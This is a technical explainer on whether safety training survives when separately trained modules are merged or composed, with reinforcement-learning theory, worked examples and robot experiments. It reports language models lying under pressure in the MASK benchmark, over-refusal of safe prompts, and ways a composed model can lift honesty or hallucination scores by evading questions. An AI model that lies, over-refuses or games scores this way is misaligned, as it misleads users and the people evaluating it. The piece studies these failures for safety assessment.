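# Do safety properties survive when separately trained value modules are combined?

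## What is combined, and what it means for safety to survive

Model composition means building an AI system from parts that were trained separately. For example, a developer may start with a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, then add separately trained parts for mathematics or a company's writing style. This avoids retraining the whole system for every new combination of goals. But the safety training may not still work afterwards, because the added parts may have been trained without any examples of harmful requests.

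A value module is any separately trained part that shifts a model's choices toward some reward. It can be a value function, a small tuned model, a change to the weights or a learned prompt. "Value" here means an estimate of future reward, not moral values. The safety-trained base is the model that receives the modules.

### How values become choices

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness, scaled by a temperature α.

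The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected future reward plus future entropy after taking action a in state s. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, set out how it fits together with the policy and with the soft value V(s), which measures how good the state is as a whole:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summing over all actions

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

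Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The log-sum-exp in the first line is a softened maximum that becomes the ordinary maximum as α approaches zero.

Suppose a model can decline a harmful request, ask what the user intends, or comply. Safety training has given these three replies Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and α is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and V is the logarithm of 11.11, or 2.41. At α = 0.5, the same Q-values give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

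Adding a module from elsewhere whose Q-values for the same replies are 0, 0 and 3 gives sums of 2, 1 and 3. At α = 1, the chance of compliance rises from 9.0% to 66.5%. Summing Q-values is equivalent to multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each reply and rescaling the results to add up to one. The safety module is intact, but the new module's 3-point preference for complying outweighs its 2-point preference for declining. If the developer halves the new module's weight, the chance of compliance falls to 31%. Dai and Du note that separately trained parts share no common scale, so somebody has to choose the weights when combining them.

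Adding Q-values is exact when planning one step ahead, but generally not over many steps. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit on the resulting loss.

### A language model as a policy

Language models fit this scheme quite directly. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the old text with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The reward is typically zero until the reply ends, when a checker or a learned reward model scores the whole reply.

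The logits, the raw scores a model converts into token probabilities, then serve as Q-values. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. That reward may not be one anyone intended. Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Developers seldom train a language model on reward alone. They also penalise it for drifting from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training, and they measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. The best policy under this penalty has a closed form:

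π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete reply, π_ref is the reference model and β is the temperature. If the reference model refuses a certain request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and a new reward scores compliance 5 points higher than refusal, then at β = 1 the odds of compliance grow 148-fold and its probability rises to 60%. At β = 5 the probability rises only to 2.7%. The higher the temperature is relative to the reward, the more the penalty protects the reference model's refusals.

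That formula scores finished replies, but a module that acts during writing must predict the score from an unfinished one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate optimisation problem and proves that the best next-token policy is proportional to the frozen model's probability times exp(λV), where V is the expected reward if the frozen model writes the rest of the reply. This V is a plain average, unlike the soft value above. The paper's λ is an inverse temperature, so a larger λ gives the module more influence.

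### Where modules join

Mudgal and colleagues combine the parts at the logits. The base model stays frozen, a separate network estimates V for each candidate token, and the program adds these estimates to the base model's logits before choosing a token.

Other developers work on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the base model it started from. Adding it to the base, usually after multiplying it by a coefficient, transfers part of what the fine-tuning taught. Developers can add several task vectors to one base. This and related ways of averaging weights are called model merging. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters attached to a frozen model. The most common is LoRA, which stores a change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

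A module can also act on the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text, or on the input, as an instruction or a learned prompt placed before the user's text. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A written instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. Adapters that moved the activations toward those seen under an honest prompt raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively, but lying remained common under either method.

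The formulas for soft Q-functions apply to logits with little change, but they do not apply to weights. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two task vectors does not generally add the two sets of logits. Evidence about merged models therefore comes mostly from testing.

### Three meanings of survival

Saying that safety survived a combination can mean that the composed model does no worse than the safety-trained base on some safety test. Most language-model experiments make this kind of claim. Whether it holds depends on the test and on how hard the testers try to elicit unsafe behavior. A static test uses fixed prompts, while in an adaptive test the tester searches for prompts that elicit such behavior. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a study of safety-trained models merged with new skills, found that merged models built on Qwen and on Llama looked alike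 under static testing, but that the Qwen models proved fragile and the Llama models robust under adaptive testing.

Instead, theorems usually bound the regret, which is the value lost by using the composed policy rather than the best policy for the combined reward.

The strictest meaning is prohibition: the composed model never takes a forbidden action, in any state it can reach.

Bounded regret does not guarantee a good test result. In the example with three replies, the composed policy is optimal for the summed reward, so its regret is zero, yet compliance with the harmful request rose from 9.0% to 66.5% because the summed reward rewarded compliance. Bounded regret also does not guarantee that the policy will never take a prohibited action. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action a non-zero probability, as Haarnoja and colleagues point out, so a low finite value is not enough to rule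 an action out. That requires another mechanism, such as a filter that removes the action from the list.

A clean test result is also weaker than prohibition. If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 0.7%, and that figure applies only to similar prompts. The model might also have lost the skill the developer was trying to add, in which case its regret would be large.

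Prohibition comes closest to implying one of the others. A model that never does anything forbidden will pass a test that counts exactly those acts. But it could pass by refusing everything, in which case it would have high regret and fail any test of needless refusal.

### Measuring refusal

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, the test that many of the merging studies use. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text: 200 direct requests, 100 requests with a passage of context, and 100 requests for copyrighted material. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model produces the harmful behaviour, as judged by a classifier. The researchers fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens because they found that this setting alone could change the success rate by up to 30%.

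Other researchers run the same prompts and report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) does this for merged models. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a reply can neither refuse nor give harmful help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) therefore scores each reply twice, with one classifier for unsafe content and another for refusal. Replies that fit neither category can be common. On a different set of harmful prompts, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recorded low refusal rates for Anthropic's models because the models pointed users to support services, which the classifier counted as engaging with the request.

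A HarmBench average also mixes results from different kinds of request. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models, whose mean pass rate was 0.67. If one general tendency to refuse determined the score, a single number per model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. Their best predictor of this kind had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322 on held-out answers, and using separate numbers for direct, contextual and copyright requests cut the error to 0.258. A merged model could therefore keep its average while refusing fewer direct requests and reproducing less copyrighted text, and few people would say that its safety had survived.

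Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, needs its own tests. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model refuses and then answers anyway. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused 21.6%. Some later papers, including *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), report the compliance rate on XSTest, so higher is better.

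Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones, and the test kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. It has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones was 0.89. A higher refusal rate after a merge is therefore weak evidence of better safety unless the refusal rate on safe prompts is unchanged, because the merged model may be refusing more prompts of every kind.

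### Measuring truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what the model itself holds true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness with 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. A false answer counts against the model whether or not the model holds it true.

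*HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) measures how often models invent information, which researchers call hallucination. It uses 500 difficult queries from real conversations with ChatGPT, 100 in each of five types, including requests for information the model cannot have and questions that contain errors. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer prepared with the help of web search. If the model admits it cannot do the task, its answer counts as free of hallucination, so a module that makes a model more reluctant to answer can improve this score without adding any knowledge.

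MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, distinguishes lying from being wrong. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). Testers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release for someone with an interest in the figure. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program then marks the statement made under pressure as a lie if it differs from the belief, and the belief as inaccurate if it differs from the truth.

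A model that answers 15% in both settings is therefore inaccurate but honest, while one that answers 11.4% when asked neutrally and "below 5%" in the press release is accurate but lying. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). In early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

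The honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies. A composed model can therefore raise its score by dodging the question, so a comparison with the base should also include the share of openly honest replies. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150, so a difference of two or three points between a base and its composed version is hard to interpret.

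## Tasks that can be combined without error: goals that differ only at the end

Adding soft Q-functions is generally only approximate when a task takes many steps. Some other ways of combining values are exact for tasks that differ only in the reward for the state in which they finish. A delivery robot's jobs meet this condition if the building and the penalty per metre stay the same and only the destination changes.

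### Mixing exponentiated values

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, showed that for a certain class of control problems, a mixture of controllers for solved problems is the optimal controller for a new problem. Without control, a system in this class moves from state x to state x' with probability p(x'|x). The controller can change these probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new and old ones. There is also a cost q(x) for each state the system passes through and a final cost f(x) for the state where it stops.

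Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x, which is the negative of a value. Todorov works with the exponential z(x) = exp(−v(x)), called the desirability, which obeys

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x'|x) z(x'), summing over next states

with z = exp(−f) at the final states. This equation is linear, so if two functions solve it, any weighted sum of them does too. If two problems have the same dynamics, state costs and set of final states, a weighted sum of their desirabilities therefore solves a third problem, whose values of exp(−f) are the same weighted sum.

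Suppose a corridor has three positions and an exit at each end. Without control, the system steps left or right with equal probability. Each position has a cost q of 0.223, so exp(−q) = 0.8. One controller has learned to leave by the left exit and another by the right, each with an infinite cost for the wrong exit. The table shows the two controllers' desirabilities and a mixture of them with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

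| Place | Left-exit task | Right-exit task | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Position 1 | 0.494 | 0.094 | 0.414 |
| Position 2 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Position 3 | 0.094 | 0.494 | 0.174 |
| Right exit | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The mixed column satisfies the equation without any further solving. At position 1, for example, 0.8 times the average of 0.8 and 0.235 is 0.414. The optimal controller moves to each neighbour with probability proportional to p times z, so from the middle it goes left 70% of the time.

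This is the same as mixing the two controllers, with weights that change from state to state. The right-exit controller has a weight of 20% in the middle and 57% at position 3, which is close to its goal. In this example, each controller's weight is also the chance that the mixture eventually leaves by that controller's exit. If the right exit is unsafe, the left-exit controller never uses it, but the mixture uses it 20% of the time when starting in the middle. The composition is exact, but it doesn't preserve the prohibition because the new problem allows either exit with a penalty.

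### "Do A or B" with learned Q-functions

Todorov's method had worked only for problems with known dynamics and few enough states to list in a table. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) extended it to agents that learn from rewards and are penalized for drifting from a reference policy, as language models often are in training. The paper's theorem assumes that all tasks share the same states, actions, transitions and absorbing states (those where an episode ends), and that rewards differ only in the absorbing states. The transitions must also be deterministic, so that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

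Under these assumptions, with weights w that add up to one and temperature α, the Q-function

Q = α log Σ w_k exp(Q_k/α), summing over the solved tasks

is optimal for the task whose final reward combines the old final rewards by the same formula. The proof needs deterministic transitions because a Q-value otherwise contains an average over possible next states, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. Todorov's problems avoid this difficulty because the controller sets the probabilities of the next states directly.

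The formula is a soft version of "or". With equal weights, Q-values of 2 and 0 combine to give 1.43 at α = 1 and 1.93 at α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the larger Q-value and the weights stop affecting it. A developer who wants to favour one task therefore has to accept some randomness in the policy.

van Niekerk and colleagues tested this in a simple video game in which an agent sees the screen as an 84 × 84 image and collects squares and circles in three colours. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. Taking the larger of the two Q-values at each step produced an agent that went to the nearest object of either colour, with no further training. In a second test, they combined "beige square" with "purple circle" at α = 1, and changing the weights shifted how many of each the agent collected. For "and" tasks they averaged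 the Q-values, which is only approximate.

A language model writing a single reply fits the assumptions quite well, since its transitions are deterministic. Suppose two models were trained from the same reference model at the same temperature, with rewards only for finished replies. The composed policy is then equivalent to picking one of the two models at random for each prompt and letting it write the whole reply. The chance of picking each model depends on the weights and on how highly its reward scores the reference model's replies to that prompt. If one model was trained for safety and complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, the other complies 60% of the time, and each is equally likely to be picked, the composed model complies 30.5% of the time.

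### Adding "and" and "not"

Safety requirements usually involve "and" and "not", as in "finish the task and do not finish in a harmful state". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) pointed out in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary Q-functions do not hold enough information for this. Suppose the agent in the video game is one step from a beige square, two steps from a blue circle and five steps from a blue square. Each step costs 0.1, a wanted object earns 2 and an unwanted one earns 0. The best value for "collect something blue" is 1.8, from the circle, and the best value for "collect a square" is 1.9, from the beige square. Neither value is based on the blue square, the only object that satisfies both goals.

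The solution is an extended value function, which has a separate entry for every goal. While learning an entry, the agent receives a very large penalty whenever it finishes at a different goal. Since the best path to a goal is the same in every task, an entry is the reward collected along that path plus the task's reward for finishing there. Entries from different tasks can then be combined goal by goal. "Or" takes the larger entry and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" swaps the high and low final rewards. The agent heads for the goal with the highest resulting entry.

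| Goal | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue and not square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beige square, 1 step | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Blue circle, 2 steps | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Blue square, 5 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that these rules give optimal policies under the same assumptions about dynamics and final rewards. In a grid world of four connected rooms, they trained an agent on two tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room", and it could then solve all 16 logical combinations of them. For "neither", it went to the bottom right room, where neither training task had offered a reward.

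They also relaxed the assumptions by making moves slip at random, adding rewards along the way and letting tasks end in different states. Over 100,000 episodes, most of the composed policies were still optimal or close to it. But they measured average return, which can stay high even if the agent occasionally finishes in the wrong room.

The "and" rule takes the smaller entry, so no other module can raise a final state's value above the one the safety module gives it. Adding Q-values lacks this advantage. In the earlier example with three replies, it let a new module's strong preference for complying outweigh the safety module's preference for declining.

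This still does not prohibit the agent from ending in an unwanted state. If the blue square in the example were more than 21 steps away, the optimal agent would take the unwanted beige square next to it, because the penalty for the walk would exceed the reward. The developer can prevent this by making the penalty for harmful final states larger than the penalty for any path the agent might need to take. This works only if the agent can reach an acceptable final state and the other modules do not penalise all the acceptable states more heavily than the harmful ones.

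Much of the training in this method is unnecessary. When there are only two possible final rewards, each goal's entry has only two forms, one for when the goal is wanted and one for when it is not. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, proved that two value functions are therefore enough, one for a task that rewards every goal and one for a task that rewards none. To compose a task, the developer lists the wanted goals and copies the matching entries. In grid worlds with 4, 8 and 16 goals, this reached the same final returns as the original method with less training. This matters for safety because everything specific to a task is in a list of acceptable final states, which a person can check.

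The two authors also gave a counterexample that shows how badly the method can fail when transitions are random. Every non-empty set of goals has its own action, which takes the agent to a random member of that set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. If two goals are wanted and each is worth 1, the action for exactly that pair earns 0.875 on average. An action that leads to just one of them earns 0.5, and an action that spreads over the pair and a third goal earns 0.61. Each set of wanted goals has a different best action, so ten goals produce 1,023 of them, and no small collection of value functions can cover them all.

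Ordinary randomness in the agent's moves did less damage. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof replaced the intended move with a random one up to half the time in the 16-goal grid world. The composed policies' returns stayed close to the best possible when random moves were rare and fell further below it as random moves became more common.

### Bounds for other combinations

Many combinations fall outside the exact family because rewards differ along the way or transitions are random. For these, combining the Q-functions with the same function f that combines the rewards gives only an approximation. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) derives the exact correction for any bounded f. The correction is the optimal value function of another task, so the agent still has to learn it. In a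 small maze with an "or" task, learning the correction took fewer iterations than learning the combined task from scratch.

Some limits on the error require no further learning. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) proved that the true value of an "or" task is at least the larger of the two Q-values, since the agent can follow the better of the two policies. The true value of an "and" task is at most the smaller Q-value, because no policy can earn more of the lower reward than the best policy for either task earns of its own reward. These inequalities hold even when transitions are random and the agent receives rewards at every step.

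For "and", though, the free inequality points the wrong way for safety. It limits how well the composed agent can do, whereas a guarantee has to say how badly it can do. The missing side depends on the mismatch

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state − Q(s, a)

where r is the combined reward, Q is the guess and V is the soft value computed from Q. If Δ is zero everywhere, the guess is exact.

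Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, showed that the smallest and largest values of Δ give a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value Q*, whatever the guess:

r + γ(E[V] + min Δ/(1 − γ)) ≤ Q* ≤ r + γ(E[V] + max Δ/(1 − γ))

Here E[V] is the expected V of the next state. A developer who has the solved Q-functions, the combined reward and the transition probabilities can compute both bounds without training anything. But the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If Δ lies between −0.02 and 0.03 and γ is 0.99, they are 4.95 apart, which is more than the whole reward for a wanted object in the video-game example. The bounds apply to the best achievable value, so the regret of the composed policy needs a further calculation. The 2023 paper with Makarenko also bounds that regret, using the value of the composed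 policy in another auxiliary task.

In a large state space, nobody can compute Δ for every state and action. In their experiments, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni instead used the smallest and largest values in a batch of sampled data, which they acknowledge is not exact. If the composed policy goes wrong only in rare states, the sample could miss them.

### Which safety rules fit

The exact theorems can cover safety requirements that concern only the final state, such as that a robot must not park in a walkway or that a program must leave a user's files intact. If the modules meet the theorems' other assumptions and the developer combines them with "and", a large enough penalty on bad final states survives the combination.

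"Never deceive along the way" does not meet the condition that goals differ only at the end if it penalizes every deceptive step, because the honesty module would then have different step rewards from the other modules. In Todorov's equation, each module's desirability would have its own multiplier exp(−q), and a weighted sum of the desirabilities would no longer solve the equation for any of the modules.

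The theorems allow step penalties that all the modules share. In Todorov's setting, an infinite cost on a forbidden state makes that state's desirability zero. If every module has this cost, the desirability is also zero in every mixture, and the controller never enters the state. This prohibition would survive composition, but every developer would have to train with the same rule. A module trained elsewhere for another purpose will usually lack it.

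Another way is to record violations in the state. Skill Machines, a 2024 extension of the Boolean task algebra, does this, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested their method on it. "Deliver the coffee without breaking any decorations" then becomes a condition on the final state, which records whether anything broke. Every module has to be trained with this record, and something has to detect each violation.

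Detecting a broken decoration is much easier than detecting deception. A language model's state includes everything it has written, so a judge could read the finished reply and penalise any false statement. But honesty also depends on what the model believes, which is not in the text. Once the model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, the next state depends on responses the model does not control, so the transitions are no longer deterministic and the exact results for learned Q-functions no longer apply.

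## A robot that stacks blocks while avoiding an obstacle

A rule such as "never touch the obstacle" applies at every step of a movement, so the exact results for tasks that differ only at the end don't cover it. Haarnoja and colleagues tried such a rule on a real robot arm by averaging the Q-functions of two modules, one that stacks blocks and one that avoids an obstacle. They also proved a limit on how much performance this averaging can lose.

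### The experiments

The robot was a Sawyer arm with seven joints. At each step the policy chose a torque for every joint, based on the joint angles and speeds, the position of the arm's tip and the forces on it. The stacking module learned to press one Lego block onto another. It first succeeded after half an hour of training, and after two hours it succeeded in all 20 trials.

The researchers then placed a tower of Lego blocks in the way, trained a second module to avoid it, and ran the stacking, avoidance and combined policies ten times each. The stacking policy hit the tower in every run but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy brought its block close to the target but never stacked it. The combined policy avoided the tower and stacked the blocks in all ten runs.

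This is a good result for the safety module, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had also rewarded the avoidance policy for moving towards the target block, and left out only the extra reward for the precision that stacking requires. Both modules therefore directed the robot towards the same place and differed mainly in the route. The tower also stood in the same place during training and testing. With only ten runs, even a policy that had no collisions could have a true collision rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

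Haarnoja and colleagues made a closer comparison in simulation, where a flat arm had to push a cylinder to a point on a table. Each module controlled only one coordinate of the cylinder's position. Three pushed it to the left, middle or right, and a fourth pushed it to the bottom. The researchers averaged the bottom module with each of the others and compared the result with a policy trained directly for the same point. They did this for soft Q-learning, which produces maximum-entropy policies, and for two older methods, DDPG and NAF, which learn a single best action for each state. The table gives the average distance between the cylinder and its target.

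| Target | Soft Q-learning, direct | Soft Q-learning, averaged | DDPG, direct | DDPG, averaged | NAF, direct | NAF, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, averaging the modules did about as well as direct training and needed no new experience of the combined task. In one case, the combined policy pushed the cylinder to the shared target even though one of the modules never got it close on its own. A maximum-entropy policy for "push it to the left" is trained to cover every height on the table, so another module can determine the height. NAF's results were erratic, with both the best and the worst distance in the results table.

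### What averaging gets wrong

A soft maximum of Q-functions can be exact for "do A or B", but the robot has to stack the blocks and avoid the tower. Let the combined reward be the average of the two modules' rewards, r = ½(r₁ + r₂), and let

Q_Σ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

be the average of their soft Q-functions. Each Q-function includes the best future that its own module could achieve. Averaging them assumes that the robot can have both futures, although it has to follow one path. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, therefore call the resulting policy "optimistic".

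The size of the error at a single step follows from the definition of the policy. At temperature 1, log π = Q − V for each module, so

½(Q₁ + Q₂) = ½(V₁ + V₂) + log √(π₁π₂)

Taking the log-sum-exp of both sides over all actions gives the value of the state under the averaged Q-function:

V_Σ = ½(V₁ + V₂) + log Σ √(π₁π₂)

The average of the two modules' values, ½(V₁ + V₂), is therefore too high by −log Σ √(π₁π₂). The sum equals 1 if the policies are identical and is smaller otherwise, so this gap is never negative.

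Suppose the arm can go straight ahead, around the tower to the left, or around it to the right. The stacking policy gives these routes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the avoidance policy gives them 2%, 49% and 49%. Multiplying each route's two probabilities and taking the square root gives 0.126, 0.221 and 0.221. These add up to 0.569, and the gap is the negative natural log of that sum, 0.56.

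Dividing each square root by the total gives the composed policy, which goes straight ahead 22% of the time. That is far less often than the stacking policy, which does so 80% of the time, but eleven times as often as the avoidance policy. Adding the Q-functions instead of averaging them would reduce the 22% to 14%, because averaging has the same effect as adding and then doubling the temperature.

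The gap is closely related to the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give its general formula, which for order 1/2 becomes

D½(π₁‖π₂) = −2 log Σ √(π₁π₂)

This is the only order at which swapping the two distributions never changes the divergence. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite when they share no outcome. The one-step gap is half the divergence.

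### Limits on the error and the regret

The gap matters in every state that the robot may reach later. Lemma 1 of Haarnoja and colleagues adds up these gaps to limit the error in the averaged Q-function. If Q* is the true optimal soft Q-function for the combined reward, then

Q_Σ(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_Σ(s, a) − C*(s, a)

where C* is the function that this update eventually settles on:

C(s, a) ← γ × the expected value of [D½(π₁‖π₂) in the next state s' + the largest C(s', a') over actions a']

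The calculation starts with C at zero everywhere. Each update adds the modules' disagreement in the next state to the highest C of any action available there, then discounts the sum. C* is thus the total discounted disagreement that an opponent would accumulate by steering the robot towards the states where the two modules disagree most.

The paper states the lemma with the full divergence, but its proof gives half of it, which matches the one-step gap above. Hunt and colleagues derived a formula for any pair of weights b and 1 − b, which multiplies the divergence of order b by 1 − b. This also gives one half when the weights are equal. Both versions of the lemma are true, since a larger C* only weakens the claim, but the published version makes C* twice as large as it needs to be.

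The lemma's upper bound, that averaging never underestimates the true value, does not require maximum-entropy policies. Adamczyk and colleagues proved the same bound for ordinary reinforcement learning with any non-negative weights.

An error in the Q-function is not yet a loss of performance. Theorem 1 limits the regret of the composed policy π_Σ:

Q^π_Σ(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) − D*(s, a)

Here Q^π_Σ is the value of following the composed policy after the first action, and D* is what this update settles on:

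D(s, a) ← γ × the expected value of [C*(s', a') + D(s', a')], with a' drawn from the composed policy

In words, D* follows the composed policy into the future and adds up the discounted C* of every action that the policy takes.

Since C* is already a sum over future steps, D* is a sum of sums and can become very large. With the halved divergence and a one-step gap of g in every state, C* = gγ/(1 − γ) and D* = g(γ/(1 − γ))². For the gap of 0.56 from the three routes, C* is 5.1 and D* is 46 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, C* is 56 and D* is about 5,500.

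In this example the true regret is zero. If the modules disagree equally in every state, the averaged Q-function is too high by the same amount for every action, which leaves the policy unchanged. The composed policy goes wrong only if some actions lead to more disagreement than others. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose" and report no value of D* for the robot.

Both results also assume that the modules' Q-functions are exactly optimal, but the robot's came from neural networks trained for a few hours at most. Adamczyk and colleagues extended their bounds to inexact Q-functions whose maximum error is known, but developers rarely know that maximum for a real robot.

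The theorem is more useful for understanding what makes modules compatible than for certifying a particular robot. Each module should leave open as many actions as its own task allows, so that the policies overlap. Hunt and colleagues went further and trained a network to estimate the error and subtract it.

### Deterministic policies and long tasks

Two deterministic policies that choose different actions in a state have no overlap there, so the sum Σ √(π₁π₂) is zero and its negative logarithm is infinite. C* and D* are then also infinite wherever the robot could reach such a state. For nearly deterministic policies, the gap is finite but can still be large. If each module's choice of torque follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, a formula that Hunt and colleagues use implies a gap of (distance between the two means)²/(8σ²). For means that are 1 apart, the gap is 0.125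 when σ is 1 and 12.5 when σ is 0.1.

DDPG's deterministic policies combined quite well in the pushing task, although Haarnoja and colleagues concluded that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition. The bound on the loss is infinite for such policies, but the actual loss can still be small.

The temperature helps explain this. The theorem is stated for a temperature of 1, and at temperature α the gap becomes −α log Σ √(π₁π₂). If α approaches zero while the Q-values stay fixed, the logarithm grows without limit but α shrinks just as fast, so the gap approaches a finite number, the average of the two modules' highest Q-values minus the highest averaged Q-value.

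Suppose the stacking module assigns a value of 2 to going straight and 1 to going around, while the avoidance module assigns them 0 and 3. The modules' highest values average 2.5, but the highest averaged value is 2 (for going around), so the gap is 0.5.

The error also grows with the length of the task. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) calculates the error backwards from the end of a task with a fixed number of steps. At the last step, the averaged Q-function is exact because there are no later steps whose value it could overestimate. One step earlier, it is wrong by the expected gap at the last step. Each step further back adds more disagreement between the modules to the error, which disappears only if their Q-functions are the same.

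In one set of tests, an arm with seven joints had to reach a target among obstacles. At each moment, it chose the acceleration that scored highest under the product of several policies. The obstacle module gave zero probability to any acceleration that failed to slow the arm enough as it approached a nearby obstacle. The researchers ran each of six scenes 100 times, and the arm never collided. It reached the target in all 100 runs with one obstacle, but in only 46 runs in the hardest scene, where obstacles formed a cage around the target. When the arm also had to arrive at a particular angle, this fell to 14.

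Looking only one step ahead therefore made the arm fail its task but caused no collisions, because no other module could raise a probability of zero. Urain and colleagues suggest adding a whole-path planner for such difficult scenes.

### From regret to collisions

A policy with zero regret can still hit the tower, because the best policy for the combined reward will hit it if going around would lose more reward than the collision.

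A limit on collisions requires one more step, which the 2018 paper does not include but which takes only elementary algebra. Let K be the cost of each collision in the combined reward. For a given starting state and first action, the value of any policy is

U − K × N

where N is the expected number of collisions and U is everything else, including the reward for stacking and the entropy bonus. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible U, and let D be the theorem's limit on the regret, D*, for this state and action. If the best policy has U* and N*, and the composed policy has U_Σ and N_Σ, the theorem says that

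(U* − K N*) − (U_Σ − K N_Σ) ≤ D

Rearranging gives K(N_Σ − N*) ≤ D + U_Σ − U*. Since U_Σ cannot exceed U* by more than B,

N_Σ ≤ N* + (D + B)/K

The composed policy's expected collisions therefore exceed those of the best policy by at most (D + B)/K. If some policy never collides, we can get a stronger bound. The best policy is worth at least as much as the collision-free one, so the composed policy's value is at most D below that of the collision-free policy. The same algebra then gives N_Σ ≤ (D + B)/K, without the N* term.

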